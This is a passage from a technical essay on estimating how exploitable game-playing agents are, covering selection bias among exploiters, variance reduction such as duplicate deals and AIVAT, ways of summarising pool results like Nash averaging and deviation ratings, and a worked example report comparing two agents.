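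Their own method simulates the pairings that are both uncertain and important to the equilibrium, and predicts the others from earlier results. In a game about dividing soldiers between battlefields, this led to an exploitability of 0.082, compared with 0.116 for choosing pairings by uncertainty alone and 0.162 for choosing them at random. The method also chooses some pairings at random, because its predictions can be wrong about pairings that nobody has simulated. The same precaution makes sense for a pool of exploiters, especially if the evaluator ranks them by a model's predictions before they have played a game.

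Uneven allocation creates a statistical problem because the formula in the previous subsection assumes that the evaluator fixed N in advance. An evaluator who keeps playing until an exploiter looks successful will often stop during a lucky streak. For example, someone who tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches will get a false alarm about 19% of the time.

Lanier and colleagues therefore use a margin that remains valid when earlier results determine what to simulate next and when to stop. A simple version divides the allowed error among all possible numbers of games, giving N games a share of 1/(N(N + 1)), since these shares add up to 1:

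margin = √( ln( K × N × (N + 1) / δ ) / (2N) )

For ten exploiters, 1,000 games and δ = 0.05, this margin is 9.8 points, compared with 5.1 if N is fixed. More refined formulas give smaller margins. The evaluator can avoid these formulas by using any sensible rule to find the best exploiter, then playing a fixed number of fresh games with it.

### Removing luck from each game

Selection bias is proportional to the standard error, so measuring each score more precisely also reduces the bias. An evaluator can do this by running more games or, in card games, by correcting the scores for some of the luck.

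One method is to play *duplicate deals*, in which the players replay each deal with their cards swapped. This can work well in Kuhn poker, the three-card game from earlier. If the player in the second seat always calls and never bets, one best response is to bet the king and check the other two cards.

| Two cards dealt | Exploiter gets the higher card | Exploiter gets the lower card | Average of the pair |
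|---|---|---|---|
| King and queen | +2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| King and jack | +2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Queen and jack | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The exploiter wins an average of 1/3 of a chip per hand whether two hands are dealt independently or as a duplicate pair, but duplication reduces the variance of their average from 17/18 to 1/18. The evaluator then needs only a seventeenth as many hands for the same precision. The reduction is usually smaller in larger games, where players make more choices and may act randomly. When computing margins, the evaluator should count each pair as one observation, because its two results aren't independent. Human players should not see both versions of a deal, since they might remember the cards.

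Luck can still have a large effect on a poker result after many hands. The program Claudico lost a match against four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. After 80,000 hands over seven days, the result was still on the edge of statistical significance, according to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016).

Their method, AIVAT, corrects each result for lucky cards and lucky choices. It relies on a function v that estimates how much a player can expect to win after each possible event. When the evaluator knows the probability p(a) of each event a, the correction is:

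correction = [ sum over a of p(a) × v(a) ] − v(the event that happened)

Suppose the agent bets with probability 0.6, and v estimates that the exploiter will win 2 chips on average after a bet and lose 1 after a check. The estimate before the agent acts is then 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 chips. AIVAT subtracts 1.2 from the exploiter's result if the agent bets and adds 1.8 if it checks. These corrections average to zero (0.6 × −1.2 + 0.4 × 1.8), so they don't change the expected score even if v is inaccurate, but a more accurate v removes more of the luck.

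AIVAT also uses the agent's policy to consider hands the agent didn't hold. The exploiter can't see the agent's cards, so it would have acted the same way against any hand the agent played with the same visible actions. The evaluator can therefore average the result over every hand the agent might have held, weighting each by how likely the agent was to hold it and play it as observed.

Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT can reduce the number of hands needed in no-limit hold'em by more than a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) tested it on a million hands that a simple program played against itself, and the standard deviation fell by 68%. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so this also reduces it by about a factor of ten.

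AIVAT suits exploitability tests well because the evaluator often knows the agent's probabilities and, if the exploiter is a program, the exploiter's too. If the evaluator knew both policies and had a perfect v, AIVAT would remove all the variance in a suitably structured game. If the evaluator knows neither policy, AIVAT can correct only for the cards. The corrected results can fall outside the game's normal range of payoffs, so Hoeffding's margin must be calculated with a new range.

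#### Choosing the correction in advance

The guarantee that v can't bias the result holds only if the evaluator fixes v before seeing the games. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) instead took 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus played against professionals and adjusted v to make the corrected results vary as little as possible on those same hands. Every player then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand (with standard errors between 0.025 and 0.113), which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

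They then adjusted v towards a chosen conclusion and could make the same player appear to be a significant winner or a significant loser. They stress that the original Pluribus results were correct. An evaluator who tries several versions of v and keeps the one with the most striking exploit score makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

Kim and Sandholm also reduce the number of hands needed by up to 43% by giving less weight to hands where v is uncertain. This can introduce bias, though they think a game-playing agent is unlikely to be able to take advantage of it. The risk seems greater when measuring exploits. An exploiter may win by steering the agent into unusual positions, where v is likely to be least certain. Giving those hands less weight could hide the weakness.

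### Checkpoints, seeds and versions of the agent

K in these formulas should count every candidate the evaluator compared, including those left out of the report. Training programs usually save many versions of an exploiter, called checkpoints, and researchers often repeat training from several random seeds. Four runs with 50 checkpoints each give 200 candidates. If they all have a true win rate of 35% and play 100 games each, the highest measured win rate will be about 48%. The peak of a noisy training curve is biased upward for the same reason.

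Keeping only the final checkpoint avoids selecting among checkpoints but can miss a better exploiter, as in Laser Tag, so replaying the best checkpoint is safer. Averaging over seeds, as Naboulsi did with five exploiters at each calibration point, shows what a typical run finds. For an exploitability estimate, the evaluator should instead treat each seed as a separate exploiter.

Choosing the version of the agent that tests best causes a more dangerous error, because it makes the agent look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions against one exploiter for 100 games each, and the exploiter's true win rate is 35% against all of them. The lowest measured win rate will be about 26%, and the developer will release the version with that result.

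van Hasselt discusses a similar case in which researchers compared settings for a classifier that was really no better than guessing, with an error rate of 50%. Reporting the best setting's score suggested an error rate of 41.7%, while cross-validation gave 54.2%. The developer in the earlier example should run fresh games on the chosen version, ideally with held-out exploiters, since new games against the old one correct only for luck.

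Setting negative estimates to zero also raises the average estimate. For a perfect agent with one exploiter whose true score is zero, the average becomes about 0.4 standard errors instead of zero. Naboulsi does this for the trained bidding policies, where the effect is tiny. But it also hides clearly negative estimates, which are a warning sign.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Selection bias raises the estimate, and the coverage gap lowers it:

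expected highest score = exploitability − coverage gap + selection bias

Suppose an undiscovered exploiter would beat an agent in 60% of games, and each of the evaluator's fifty exploiters has a true win rate of 35% against it.

| Games per exploiter | Coverage gap | Selection bias | Expected estimate | Error against the true 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 points | 11 points | 46% | −14 points |
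| 10,000 | 25 points | 1 point | 36% | −24 points |

With more games, the estimate describes the pool more accurately but moves further from the agent's true exploitability. If the missing exploiter won 46% of games, the two errors would roughly cancel at 100 games each, but the evaluator could not know this. Uncorrected selection bias is therefore not a sensible allowance for missing exploiters, because its size depends on the number of candidates and games, which need not be related to what the pool lacks.

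Confidence bounds are also limited to the pool. Adding a margin to every score gives an upper bound on within-pool exploitability, provided the evaluator assumes that any exploiter that hasn't played could win every game. Lanier and colleagues make this kind of pessimistic assumption about pairings they haven't simulated. Their guarantee covers deviations to any policy in the two pools, but not to policies outside them.

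A lower bound on one exploiter's win rate can show that an agent is exploitable, whatever the rest of the pool looks like. For example, it is enough if fresh games show that the exploiter almost certainly wins at least 55% of the time in a fair game. A low upper bound for the pool doesn't rule out stronger opponents outside it. With enough independent episodes, random play's within-pool score would fall towards its true value of zero, but PiBot's would stay near 81, far below its true exploitability of 1,000.

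## Choosing the summary figures and reporting them

Even with reliable scores for every exploiter, an evaluator has to choose which figures to put at the top of a report. Of the four exploiters tested against agents A and B earlier, three each win 5% of games against A and the fourth wins 95%, while all four each win 35% against B. A good summary should show that A has a serious weakness. It should also stay the same when the evaluator adds six more weak exploiters that each win 5% against A and 35% against B, because neither agent has become harder to beat.

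The safest choice is to print every score, so that readers can calculate any other figure and catch mistakes. Lanctot and colleagues published the results of all 43 rock-paper-scissors programs against each other. They also list the parts of their combined score, which is average winnings minus within-pool exploitability, and this lets readers catch an error that they couldn't find from the combined scores alone. A Q-learner that remembers ten rounds has average winnings of −0.52 and within-pool exploitability of 8.62, so its combined score should be −9.14, but they give it as 8.10 and call this agent the best of their baseline learning agents. The best agent in that table is a variant of DQN, another learning algorithm, with a score of 12.75 − 11.20 = 1.55.

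A full list doesn't make the decision, though, and few people will read one with hundreds of entries.

### The maximum and the mean of the worst quarter

Adding the six weak exploiters leaves the maximum at 95% for A and 35% for B. However, the maximum can miss exploiters outside the pool, and lucky scores can inflate it.

Averaging only the most successful quarter of the exploiters looks like a reasonable compromise, because it is less noisy than a single score and ignores most of the harmless exploiters. With four exploiters, a quarter of the pool is just the fourth exploiter, so A's figure is 95%. With ten, a quarter is two and a half exploiters, so the calculation takes the fourth exploiter and one and a half weak ones:

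(95% + 1.5 × 5%) / 2.5 = 41%

A's figure has fallen by more than half, although the fourth exploiter still wins 95% of its games. If one of n exploiters wins 95% of its games and the rest win 5%, the worst-quarter mean is 5% + 360%/n (for n of at least four). A ties with B at twelve exploiters and looks safer with more. Rounding also affects A's figure, because a quarter of ten exploiters is two and a half. Rounding up to three gives 35%, the same as B's figure, and rounding down to two gives 50%.

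Averaging a fixed number of exploiters, such as the worst three, prevents this dilution. But A then scores (95% + 5% + 5%) / 3 = 35% even in the original pool, which ties it with B.

A worst-quarter mean makes more sense for situations that arise with known frequencies, such as deals of cards, than for a pool of opponents, because a quarter of all deals is a real share of what the agent will face. What a quarter of the pool represents depends on how many exploiters the evaluator collected.

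### Average winnings minus exploitability

Lanctot and colleagues' combined score rewards an agent for beating the pool and penalises it for its worst result. To apply it to A and B, we can count a win as 1 and a loss as −1. A then averages 0.9 against each weak exploiter and −0.9 against the fourth.

| | A, four exploiters | A, ten exploiters | B, either pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average winnings | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
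| Within-pool exploitability | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| Combined score | −0.45 | −0.18 | 0.60 |

The combined score puts B first in both pools, although A's score improves as the pool gains weak exploiters. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that evaluators could weight the two parts differently to suit their purpose, and then the order can change. With ten exploiters, A comes first if exploitability gets less than 35% of the weight that average winnings get. With four exploiters, the threshold is 12.5%. An evaluator who sets the weight after seeing the results can therefore often decide which agent comes first.

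Adding the parts together also hides how an agent got its score. RobertoT and PhasenBott have similar combined scores, 127.6 and 120.5, but PhasenBott's worst result is more than twice as bad.

The combined score also doesn't reflect any weakness that the pool fails to exploit. The player based on the largest Chinchilla language model scores 155.2, which would put it fourth among the 43 programs. Using its true exploitability of 1,000 instead of the pool's 45.8 would make the score 201 − 1,000 = −799.

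### Scores as a share of what a best response could earn

Murgoci and colleagues divided an agent's winnings by those of a best response, which gives the share of the available winnings that the agent took. In Kuhn poker, for example, equilibrium play wins 0.166 chips per hand from one of their weak players, who always bets queens, and a similar 0.144 from another, who never bets or calls. But a best response would win 0.217 from the first player and 1 chip from the second, so equilibrium play takes 76% of what is available from the first and 14% from the second.

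When the evaluator is measuring an agent's own weakness, the same ratio is the fraction of that weakness the exploiter found. This is useful for testing exploiters in small games, where the best response is known, but bad for comparing agents, because dividing by the size of the weakness removes the difference the evaluator wants to measure. An agent that loses almost nothing and an agent that loses every game both score 100% if the exploiter plays a best response.

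In a large game, the best response is unknown, and dividing the mean by the highest score in the pool is a poor substitute for dividing by the best response's score. The resulting ratio measures how much of the known weakness a randomly chosen exploiter finds on average. A's mean of 27.5% is only 29% of its highest score because its weakness is concentrated in one place. B's mean equals its highest score, so its ratio is 100%, which makes B look more than three times as bad as A.

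### Ratings designed to ignore duplicates

Researchers who compare many agents often use ratings instead of averages. The best known is Elo, the chess rating system, which gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that developers can inflate an agent's Elo rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats to the pool.

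Elo also can't represent a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The version with a value network beat the version with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo rated the policy version highest and predicted that it would win 59% of its games against the value version, when it actually won 30%.

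#### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which uses an equilibrium to decide how much each opponent should count. For a pool of exploiters, it works as follows:

1. Treat the score table as a zero-sum game in which one player picks an agent, the other picks an exploiter, and the exploiter's win rate is the second player's payoff.
2. Find an equilibrium. If there are several, take the one with *maximum entropy*, which spreads its probabilities most evenly.
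3. Score each agent by its average result against the equilibrium mixture of exploiters.

Suppose the mixture puts probability q on the fourth exploiter. It then wins 5% + 90% × q of its games against A and 35% against B. The player picking agents always picks B in equilibrium, because any chance of picking A would let the fourth exploiter win more than 35%. For B to be the right choice, A must be no better than B against the mixture:

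5% + 90% × q ≥ 35%, so q ≥ 1/3

Every q from one third to 1 gives an equilibrium. An even mixture would put only a quarter on the fourth exploiter, which is below this range, so the most even equilibrium puts one third on it and two ninths on each of the other three. A's score is then 5% + 30% = 35%, the same as B's.

Adding the six weak exploiters leaves A and B tied at 35%, because the fourth exploiter keeps one-third of the weight and the nine weak ones share the rest. Nash averaging stops harmless duplicates from changing the result, but its average still doesn't show that one exploiter wins 95% of its games against A.

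Copies of the dangerous exploiter do change the result, even though Balduzzi and colleagues designed the method to be unaffected by copies. Suppose the evaluator adds six copies of the fourth exploiter instead. Seven of the ten exploiters are now dangerous, so spreading probability evenly across all ten gives the dangerous ones a total of 70%, which the equilibrium conditions allow. A's score rises to 68%, the same as its plain mean. This can happen only when there are several equilibria, because a single equilibrium would fix the total probability of each group of copies.

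*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises two other objections. The equilibrium may use only a few tasks, in which case most of the data has no effect on the scores. And a method that ignores copies gives the evaluator no way to make an important task count for more. In a pool of exploiters, adding copies of an opponent that the agent will meet often would not give that opponent more weight.

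#### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to games with any number of players, including games that aren't zero-sum. It uses a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which is a shared plan for choosing everyone's strategies such that no player would gain by committing to one fixed strategy in advance instead. A strategy's rating is the change in its player's expected payoff from switching from the plan to that strategy. The rating is never above zero, because a positive rating would mean the plan wasn't an equilibrium.

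When there are several equilibria, the method minimizes the largest gain from switching, fixes the ratings that can't go any lower, and repeats this for the rest. For A and B, the plan always picks B. Switching to B changes nothing, so B's rating is 0. Switching to A changes the agent's win rate by 30 − 90q percentage points, where q is the probability on the fourth exploiter. The method minimizes this by setting q = 1, which gives A a rating of −60. Adding copies of any exploiter changes neither rating.

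This is a much better result than the tie from Nash averaging, but it depends on comparing A with B. Suppose the evaluator instead compares A with an agent D, which loses 95% of its games to the first exploiter and 5% to each of the others. In equilibrium, one player picks A or D with equal probability and the other picks the first or fourth exploiter with equal probability. Both agents get a rating of 0, the highest possible, although each has an exploiter that wins 95% of its games against it. Their Nash averages are both 50%, which is how often an exploiter would win if the developer secretly tossed a coin between A and D before each game, so they understate how often each agent alone can be beaten.

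Such ties are useful for some purposes. Marris and colleagues rated language models on LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks, using data from August 2024. Four models tied for first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each was better than the others at something, such as writing code or summarising, so a buyer might reasonably conclude that the best model depends on the task. But someone measuring exploitability wants to know each agent's worst result, which a tie doesn't show.

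#### Voting

Evaluators can also treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) includes Ranked Pairs, a voting rule whose winner stays the same when someone adds copies of a candidate. But the candidates here are the agents and the voters are the exploiters, so copies of an exploiter still count as extra votes. Voting also ignores the size of each difference. Three of the four exploiters do worse against A than against B, so A wins the vote three to one, and nine to one in the larger pool.

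*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) develops a game-theoretic rating that varies with the kind of task. Its tests include choosing between language models by subject. A similar rating might help when an agent is weak only in some situations, but it would still compare agents with each other, so an evaluator would also need the worst scores.

The table shows how the summaries compare on A and B.

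| Summary | What it measures | A, four exploiters | A, ten exploiters | B, either pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Result for an opponent who picks the best exploiter in the pool | 95% | 95% | 35% |
| Mean | Result for an opponent who picks at random | 27.5% | 14% | 35% |
| Worst-quarter mean | Result for an opponent who picks at random from the best quarter | 95% | 41% | 35% |
| Combined score | Average winnings minus the worst loss | −0.45 | −0.18 | 0.60 |
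| Mean divided by maximum | How much of the known weakness a typical exploiter finds | 29% | 15% | 100% |
| Nash average | Result against an equilibrium mixture of exploiters | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Deviation rating | Change from switching to this agent in equilibrium | −60 | −60 | 0 |

For exploitability, the best headline figure is the maximum over the opponent pool. It describes one agent without reference to the other agents, and adding weak exploiters to the pool can't make the agent look less exploitable.

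### Is the maximum too pessimistic?

The maximum depends on a single opponent, which A may never meet. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014) make a similar objection to exploitability itself in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*. A best response may be far too difficult for a real opponent to find, especially if the agent's strategy is private, and exploitability does not account for this difficulty.

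Kevin Waugh played a pool of Leduc poker strategies against each other and ranked them in two ways. The correlation between exploitability and rank was only 0.15 when he ranked them by average winnings, and 0.30 when he repeatedly removed the strategy with the worst results until one was left. Exploitability was a poor guide to which strategies would do well in that pool. But the strategies weren't designed to exploit each other, so the correlations are weak evidence of how they would do against an opponent trying to exploit them.

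The objection is also weaker against a maximum over a pool, because the exploiter that beats A 95% of the time is a program somebody already has, while a best response may exist only in theory. It is still uncertain whether A's real opponents could build or obtain that exploiter.

#### Opponents of different strengths

Davis and colleagues propose testing an agent against a family of *response functions*. A response function f takes the agent's strategy π₁ and returns an opponent's strategy, and the agent's score is what it earns against that opponent:

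v_f(π₁) = u₁(π₁, f(π₁))

One response function might always return the same fixed strategy, and another might return a best response. The functions in between represent opponents who exploit the agent with varying success.

They call f a *pretty-good response* if the opponent never does better by responding to a mistaken idea of the agent's strategy than to the real one. This is the same as choosing the best reply from a limited set of strategies, so picking the best exploiter from a pool is a pretty-good response. An opponent limited to the pool can't win more than the measured amount, even if they misjudge the agent. The pool maximum, which measures the agent against the strongest opponent in the pool, therefore already fits their proposal.

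The same pool can also represent weaker opponents. Suppose an opponent tries k of the ten exploiters, chosen at random, measures their results accurately, and keeps the one that does best against the agent. The opponent has a k/10 chance of trying the dangerous exploiter, so it wins an average of 5% + 9% × k of games against A.

| Exploiters tried | Win rate against A | Win rate against B |
|---|---|---|
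| 1 | 14% | 35% |
| 3 | 32% | 35% |
| 4 | 41% | 35% |
| 7 | 68% | 35% |
| 10 | 95% | 35% |

A is the better choice against opponents who try up to three exploiters, and B is better against those who try more. The first row of the table is the mean and the last is the maximum, so readers can ask how many exploiters opponents will try instead of arguing over which of the two figures is right. The results still depend on the pool, because adding more weak exploiters would make the dangerous one seem harder to find.

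Davis and colleagues avoid this by varying how much the opponent learns about the agent. In Leduc poker, they used a tree search called UCT, which plays k practice games against the agent's strategy and then returns a response. The response is random when k is zero and approaches a best response as k grows. They also trained strategies to resist UCT opponents with a given k, and compared them with a near-equilibrium strategy that was exploitable for 0.002 bets per game.

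The specially trained strategies did better than the near-equilibrium strategy against UCT opponents that had no more practice than the strategies were trained to face. But they were highly exploitable, and opponents with much more practice beat them. If opponents will have limited practice, a developer who chooses the least exploitable strategy will win less, but a strategy suited to weak opponents can fail badly against a stronger one.

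A report can include a table of results for several levels of opponent, provided the evaluator chooses the levels before seeing the scores. Otherwise, a developer could end the table at the last row where their agent looks good. The table should always include the maximum, because it is the worst result anyone has found.

### A complete report on A and B

The following example uses invented results that match the win rates above. The game has no draws, and neither seat has an advantage. Both agents stay fixed throughout, and each exploiter plays half its games in each seat. The people who trained the exploiters could look up the agents' move probabilities. A report should say so, because outsiders may not have that access.

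**The pool.** Each exploiter played 100 games against each agent.

| Exploiter | Origin | Training effort | Did an agent train against it? | Wins against A | Wins against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hand-written rules | None | Yes, A | 4 | 33 |
| Second | Public program | None | Yes, A | 6 | 38 |
| Third | Reinforcement learning against B | 20 million games | No | 5 | 34 |
| Fourth | Reinforcement learning against A | 20 million games | No | 95 | 35 |
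| Mean | | | | 27.5% | 35% |

The exploiters' origins make A's mean less impressive. A easily beats three of them, but it had trained against two of those, and the third had learned to play against B. Only the fourth was built to beat A, and it succeeded. The exploiters' low scores against B are also weak evidence that B is hard to exploit, since even the exploiter trained against B did worse than a copy of B would.

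A second team, which had not seen these results, used a different algorithm to train a held-out exploiter, meaning one that had no part in training or selecting either agent. The exploiter trained for 60 million games, alternating between A and B. It first won half its games against A after 1 million training games and against B after 50 million.

For each agent, the evaluator chose the exploiter from the pool that did best against it and played 1,000 fresh games between the two. The evaluator then played 1,000 games between each agent and the held-out exploiter. The lower bounds use Hoeffding's inequality with a margin of √(ln(4/0.05) / 2,000), or 4.7 points, so all four hold simultaneously with at least 95% probability.

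| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| Best exploiter in the pool | Fourth | Second |
| Its win rate in the first 100 games | 95% | 38% |
| Its win rate in 1,000 fresh games | 95.0% | 35.0% |
| Lower bound | 90.3% | 30.3% |
| Held-out exploiter's win rate in 1,000 games | 97.0% | 60.0% |
| Lower bound | 92.3% | 55.3% |

The headline figures are 97% for A and 60% for B, the worst results found so far. The mean can follow, with the kind of opponent it describes: "An opponent choosing at random from our original four exploiters would win 27.5% of games against A and 35% against B. We don't expect real opponents to choose this way."

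The held-out result shows that the pool maximum was too low by at least about 2 points for A and about 25 points for B. Adding the held-out exploiter also reverses the order of the means, which are 41.4% for A and 40% for B across all five exploiters.

#### What someone could decide from it

The report is strong evidence against using A where opponents can look for weaknesses or copy other people's exploits. Two exploiters from separate searches each win more than 90% of their games against A, and the second reached an even score after only a million training games.

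B isn't safe there either if losing more than half its games would be unacceptable. If the developer has to release one of them, present evidence favors B, because its worst known result is much less severe and an opponent needed fifty times as much training to break even against it. That could change, since the first search against B failed and the second succeeded, and a third might find an even stronger opponent.

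A's developers have two working exploits to study and should fix the weaknesses behind them before running more searches, then test the repaired version against newly trained exploiters. For B, the best use of the budget is probably to continue the held-out search, whose exploiter started beating B only near the end of its training and may still have been improving.

For a private tournament whose entrants all resemble the first three exploiters, A would still be the better entry.
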